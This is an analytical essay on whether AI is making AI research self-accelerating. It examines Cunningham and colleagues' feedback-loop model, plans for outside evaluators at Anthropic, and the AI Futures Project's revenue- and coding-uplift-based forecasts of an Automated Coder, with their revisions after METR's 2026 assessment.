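Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stop adding researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It differs from a doubling of the pace, which could happen once without any further acceleration. Full automation doesn't guarantee it either, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

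Their model traces a loop. A more capable model adds to research effort, the added effort produces better algorithms, and the better algorithms produce a still more capable model. The loop sustains itself if:

Return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. They base this on algorithmic efficiency and research effort both having roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

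Nobody has measured how much one more ECI point raises research effort, so they calculate how large the increase must be for the loop to sustain itself. If research effort rises by 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one ECI point, enough to replace the original one. If it rises by less than 15%, each round adds less than the one before, and the acceleration fades unless something else keeps it going.

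For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Studies had not clearly found any productivity gain from AI at that time. If researchers then became 4 times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff poll suggests, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

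The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and estimates of that differ. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that it triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. With the 2026 figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

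The 9% overstates the growth in research effort because it measures only how much more productive people became, and research also needs chips. With Redwood's exponent of 0.55 for labor, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. That is below even the lower threshold, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and the spring of 2026.

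However, an average can hide a recent increase. If researchers were only 1.5 times as productive halfway through those 16 points, each of the last eight points corresponded to an increase of about 13% before the correction for chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the increase per point to keep growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The spring figures also predate the acceleration that METR found in October.

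The loop could weaken again even after it crosses the threshold. Agents may improve only some of the algorithms a company depends on, and the others would then increasingly hold progress back. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed by using the chip more fully. In either case, progress would speed up only temporarily.

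The model also gives a reason to be careful with revenue as an indicator. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at the work customers pay for. Research would then accelerate with little effect on revenue. However, revenue also pays for chips and data, which creates a second, slower loop, and the two loops together could take a company across the threshold when neither is strong enough alone. For now, investors finance most of the laboratories' spending, so this second loop depends as much on investors' expectations as on sales.

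### What outside evaluators could verify

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary. Raj reports that the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics.

Such evaluators could fill most of the gaps in the September figures. They could rate a sample of the index's tasks by hand, see how Anthropic weights them, and check whether the same tasks get the same ratings from a different model. At OpenAI, they could check what each intervention involved and whether the tasks in the success-rate chart became harder.

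They could also collect the numbers that Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish. One is the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, for which no public data exist. Another is how much more progress research managers would expect with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses would be imprecise but better than an outsider's assumption about the exponents.

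A randomized trial would be better still. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one for a few weeks, then compare what they accomplish. If the models were one ECI point apart, the difference would directly estimate the value that needs to reach about 15%. The teams using the previous model would have to give up their best tool, which would put the laboratory at a disadvantage against competitors, but a much smaller one than banning AI altogether.

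METR's October assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders an estimate of the company's pace that they could not have made from run rates, code shares or the index. But Anthropic's redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment where they can't follow its reasoning. Evaluators with access like an employee's would see more, but this would help the public only as far as the company let the evaluators publish their findings.

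## Forecasts that extrapolate revenue and coding uplift

Forecasters use revenue and coding uplift to predict when AI will take over most of the work of building AI. Some extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it is as large as a whole economy. Others estimate how much AI speeds up programmers now and calculate when, at the current rate of improvement, a company would no longer need them.

### Extending the revenue curve

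The simplest version comes from You and Bye. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If that revenue tripled every year, it would grow about tenfold in two years and about a thousandfold in six, matching the world economy's current size.

You and Bye call this very naive and don't consider it a reasonable forecast. They use it only to argue that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy. The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. If revenue only doubles each year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years. At 30% a year, which is fast for a mature technology giant, it takes 26 years.

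Ryan Greenblatt made a more careful estimate in 2025, in reply to a similar exercise by the researcher Ege Erdil. He asked when AI might account for 20% of US economic output:

1. AI companies would earn about $20 billion in 2025, perhaps half of it in the US.
2. Each dollar of revenue might add $10 to output, because customers keep most of the value.
3. A fifth of US output is about $6 trillion, so US revenue would have to reach $600 billion.
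4. That is 60 times $10 billion, which takes just under four years if revenue triples annually.

This gives a date in the first half of 2029. The second step is the weakest. If a dollar of revenue adds only $3 to output, the companies need $2 trillion and the date is about a year later. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that revenue would keep up this pace and pass $600 billion before 2030, and he said he didn't particularly like the method.

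Revenue has so far exceeded his projection, which has it tripling from $20 billion to $60 billion in 2026. Anthropic booked $33 billion in the first nine months, and OpenAI reportedly earned about $17 billion in the second and third quarters. If both companies hold their latest run rates through December, their combined revenue for the year will exceed $80 billion, even without OpenAI's first quarter. But the multiplier of ten is still a guess, and it can't be tested against the companies' accounts.

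Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, raised two objections to such extrapolations. One is that the answer depends on which company's revenue you extend, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's also give different dates. In 2025, Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold to $9 billion, and OpenAI's grew about 3.8-fold to about $21 billion. If both had kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would have reached $1 trillion in early 2028, about nine months before OpenAI.

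His other objection is that startups' growth usually slows as they get bigger, so a constant growth rate is a bad default assumption. No company's revenue has ever approached the size of the world economy, and precedent alone would suggest that AI revenue never will. Anyone who thinks AI will break the pattern needs a reason, and the obvious one is that the models will keep getting much better. The forecast then depends on a view about capability, which forecasters were supposed to get from the revenue curve.

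I find this objection convincing as a criticism of any particular date.

Persistent growth can still be informative. Another participant in the same discussion suggested watching whether AI companies still more than double their revenue each year once it reaches about $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic meet that test together for now, though neither has reached $100 billion on its own. Their combined run rate was about $121 billion in September 2026, and even at that summer's slower pace it would double in seven to ten months.

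### Tying revenue to capability

Lifland and his colleagues have since tried to meet the second objection by making revenue depend on capability instead of time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

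The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. It now sees large weaknesses in that method, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026 it added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results.

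The revenue method starts from a pattern in past data. The leading developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI:

Future revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI points gained / 15)

The forecasters extend this curve until it reaches their guess at the leading company's revenue when it first builds an Automated Coder. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them suggested that a yardstick could be whether revenue from AI coding is about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. But competition could hold prices far below what the engineers earned, and a company could use an Automated Coder internally for months before selling it.

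The table shows how much the guess matters. It starts from Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July 2026. The two milestone values are only illustrations.

| Annual revenue growth | Time to reach $500 billion | Time to reach $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 22 months | 37 months |
| 6x | 14 months | 23 months |
| 10x | 11 months | 18 months |

The forecasters assume growth of 5x to 7x a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. They chose a lower rate because they expected growth to slow soon and because the fit leaves out other influences on revenue. One is the share of its computing power that a company uses to serve customers. If a company short of chips raises that share from 40% to 60%, it can sell 50% more without a better model. Another is the profit margin on those sales. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not rise exponentially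 with the ECI.

Tying revenue to the ECI instead of to time also changes the forecast only if capability growth speeds up or slows down, for example because AI accelerates research or companies build fewer data centers. The ECI has recently risen by about 15 points a year, and at that pace tenfold revenue growth per 15 points is the same as tenfold growth per year.

The autumn of 2026 was such a case, and the fit predicted revenue poorly. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. At 30 points a year, the fit implies that revenue grows a hundredfold annually. But Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, an annual growth rate of 2.4x. Even the forecasters' cautious estimate of 5x to 7x a year would have put it between $97 billion and $106 billion by then.

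Three months is a short test, and revenue may catch up once Anthropic releases the models behind the acceleration.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project prefers its uplift method. A coding uplift of 1x means that AI gives no speed-up, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. They assume that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

Months to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

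Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put coding uplift in August 2026 at 2x and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x, with uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
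|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Milestone uplift of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift chosen as the milestone affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. This is the main reason the forecasters trust uplift more than revenue, since they have a rough idea of how large the speed-up would be when AI can do all the coding, but little idea of what the company would be earning. They also think uplift minus 1 grows more steadily with capability than time horizons do.

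Anthropic's current revenue is known to within a few percent, while estimates of current coding uplift differ severalfold. Starting a forecast from an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x delays the Automated Coder by a year. Raising the revenue milestone from $500 billion to $2 trillion adds only nine months if revenue grows sixfold a year.

The full model drops the constant doubling time and models automation explicitly. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set the curve's ceiling above 100%, so the share eventually reaches 100% and people no longer do any task better than AI. They calibrate the curve to today's uplift and its growth rate, then read off when the share reaches 100%. In this model, uplift grows almost exponentially at first and faster as the share nears 100%.

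A reader of the AI Futures Project's post quoted the model website's results for Kokotajlo's inputs. The uplift method had a weight of 49.9%. Its median date for an Automated Coder was October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple calculation's, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

Another reader questioned whether any speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without its programmers. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5% at their old pace, coding uplift is 20x, which is Kokotajlo's milestone. But if the company fires its programmers, the last 5% never gets done. The company would therefore rather lose AI and work slowly than lose its programmers and have software it can't finish. Someone replied that AI will take over coding gradually until it needs no human help, so uplift is a usable proxy for how close it is to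 that point.

The reply is reasonable if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones, but they may not. Programmers also work out what a vague request means and notice when a finished program does the wrong thing. AI could become very fast at the rest of the job before it can do either. Evidence that teams without programmers can ship reliable software would bear more directly on the milestone.

### How far the uplift inputs rest on surveys

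Kokotajlo's 2x estimate combines several kinds of evidence. He treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, based on METR's second randomized trial, whose higher estimate is about 1.2x. He also considers Greenblatt's private estimate that AI had made AI researchers 1.7 times as productive, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4x.

The trial began a year before the forecast, so its results don't describe coding uplift in August 2026. If uplift was 1.2x in November 2025 and the excess over 1x then doubled every 5 months, uplift would have reached about 1.7x by August. Starting from 1.7x instead of 1.2x, the Automated Coder would arrive in about 24 months instead of 33. METR also considers its estimates too low, so 2x is a defensible starting point.

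The doubling time has much weaker support. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, released seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of two months. But Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index, so the forecasters replace its release date with the date when the trend would have reached its level. This lengthens the gap between the two models to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

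The two surveys are not closely comparable. The first figure is the median among people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large answers. The result is also very sensitive to the first figure, because that figure is so close to 1. The adjusted doubling time is 2.6 months if the true uplift with Sonnet 4.5 was 1.1x, and 4.9 months if it was 1.5x. A self-reported estimate from a few dozen people is too imprecise to distinguish between those values.

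Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time much unless the bias has grown. It may well have grown, because if staff answer for the tasks they do now, as METR suspects, their overestimate increases as AI gets faster at those tasks. If the first answer was accurate and the 4x should have been 2x, the adjusted doubling time is 6.3 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in the autumn of 2028.

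He chose 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied. His forecast therefore depends less on the surveys, which measure uplift poorly, and more on the judgment of a few well-informed people, who may all have heard the same things from the same laboratories.

### Three methods that agree

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder. He took this as some reason for confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without first working out the dates they implied.

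The agreement is weak evidence, because one person with an existing view chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already mid-2028 in April. Someone who expects it then will tend to find a 5-month doubling time more plausible than a 10-month one, even without doing the calculation. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs.

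The methods also share a model. Each method sets the capability that an Automated Coder needs, and the model uses the same projections of computing power and research progress to determine when AI reaches it. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, notes that some of those projections had not been updated since December 2025. An error in the projections would move all three dates in the same direction.

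Kokotajlo cites a fourth method, which compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, the scenario he and others published in April 2025. The scenario reaches the equivalent of an Automated Coder at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the milestone would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. The comparison can show whether progress is behind the scenario, but it is hardly an independent check on Kokotajlo's judgment because he was the scenario's lead author.

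Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if different people had independently chosen the inputs for each. The other two forecasters were also less willing to trust the model. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had rightly done with an earlier version. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### How earlier forecasts did

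Most revenue forecasts have been too low, including the companies' own. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic's "base case" for 2025 was about $2 billion. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in revenue that year.

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected $100 billion in revenue for 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly. A year after the projection, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, so one more doubling would reach the 2028 figure. Anthropic's run rate has grown even faster, from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months.

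A claim about revenue can be hard to score if it's unclear whether "revenue" means the run rate or the total for the year. In an interview covered by Ma (2025), Sam Altman was asked about OpenAI's reported annual revenue of $13 billion and replied that the company was doing "well more" than that. OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion in August 2025 and about $21 billion at the end of the year, so he was probably right about the run rate that autumn, but that doesn't mean OpenAI earned well over $13 billion in 2025.

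*AI 2027* forecast revenue well. It started from OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, assumed that growth would gradually slow, and projected $45 billion in 2026 for its fictional leading company. If Anthropic's sales merely hold at October's level until the end of December, it will book about $53 billion for the year, or roughly $45 billion after subtracting its partners' fees.

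The scenario's forecast of uplift was much less accurate. In an earlier comparison, the AI Futures Project found revenue at about 80% of the predicted level but uplift at only 17%. Part of the uplift shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Even so, anyone who inferred from revenue that research automation was also nearly on track would have been badly wrong.

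The group's forecasts of coding automation have also moved a lot in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, which introduced revenue and uplift, made the dates only slightly earlier.

### The November update

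*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change in November, in response to METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, rather than to revenue. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

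All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

The new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic producing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't examine the most important data. If progress is really 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI speeds up progress only 1.2-fold.

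In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reaches a different conclusion, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier, but thinks that people who needed METR's report to change their minds had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work at the laboratories contradicts the forecasts. From June to October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons would predict. He finds a similar gap in data from Google. His argument is a good reason not to assume that faster progress on benchmarks carries over to everyday research. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not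 released comparable figures, so he can't settle whether METR was right about the company whose acceleration changed the forecasts.
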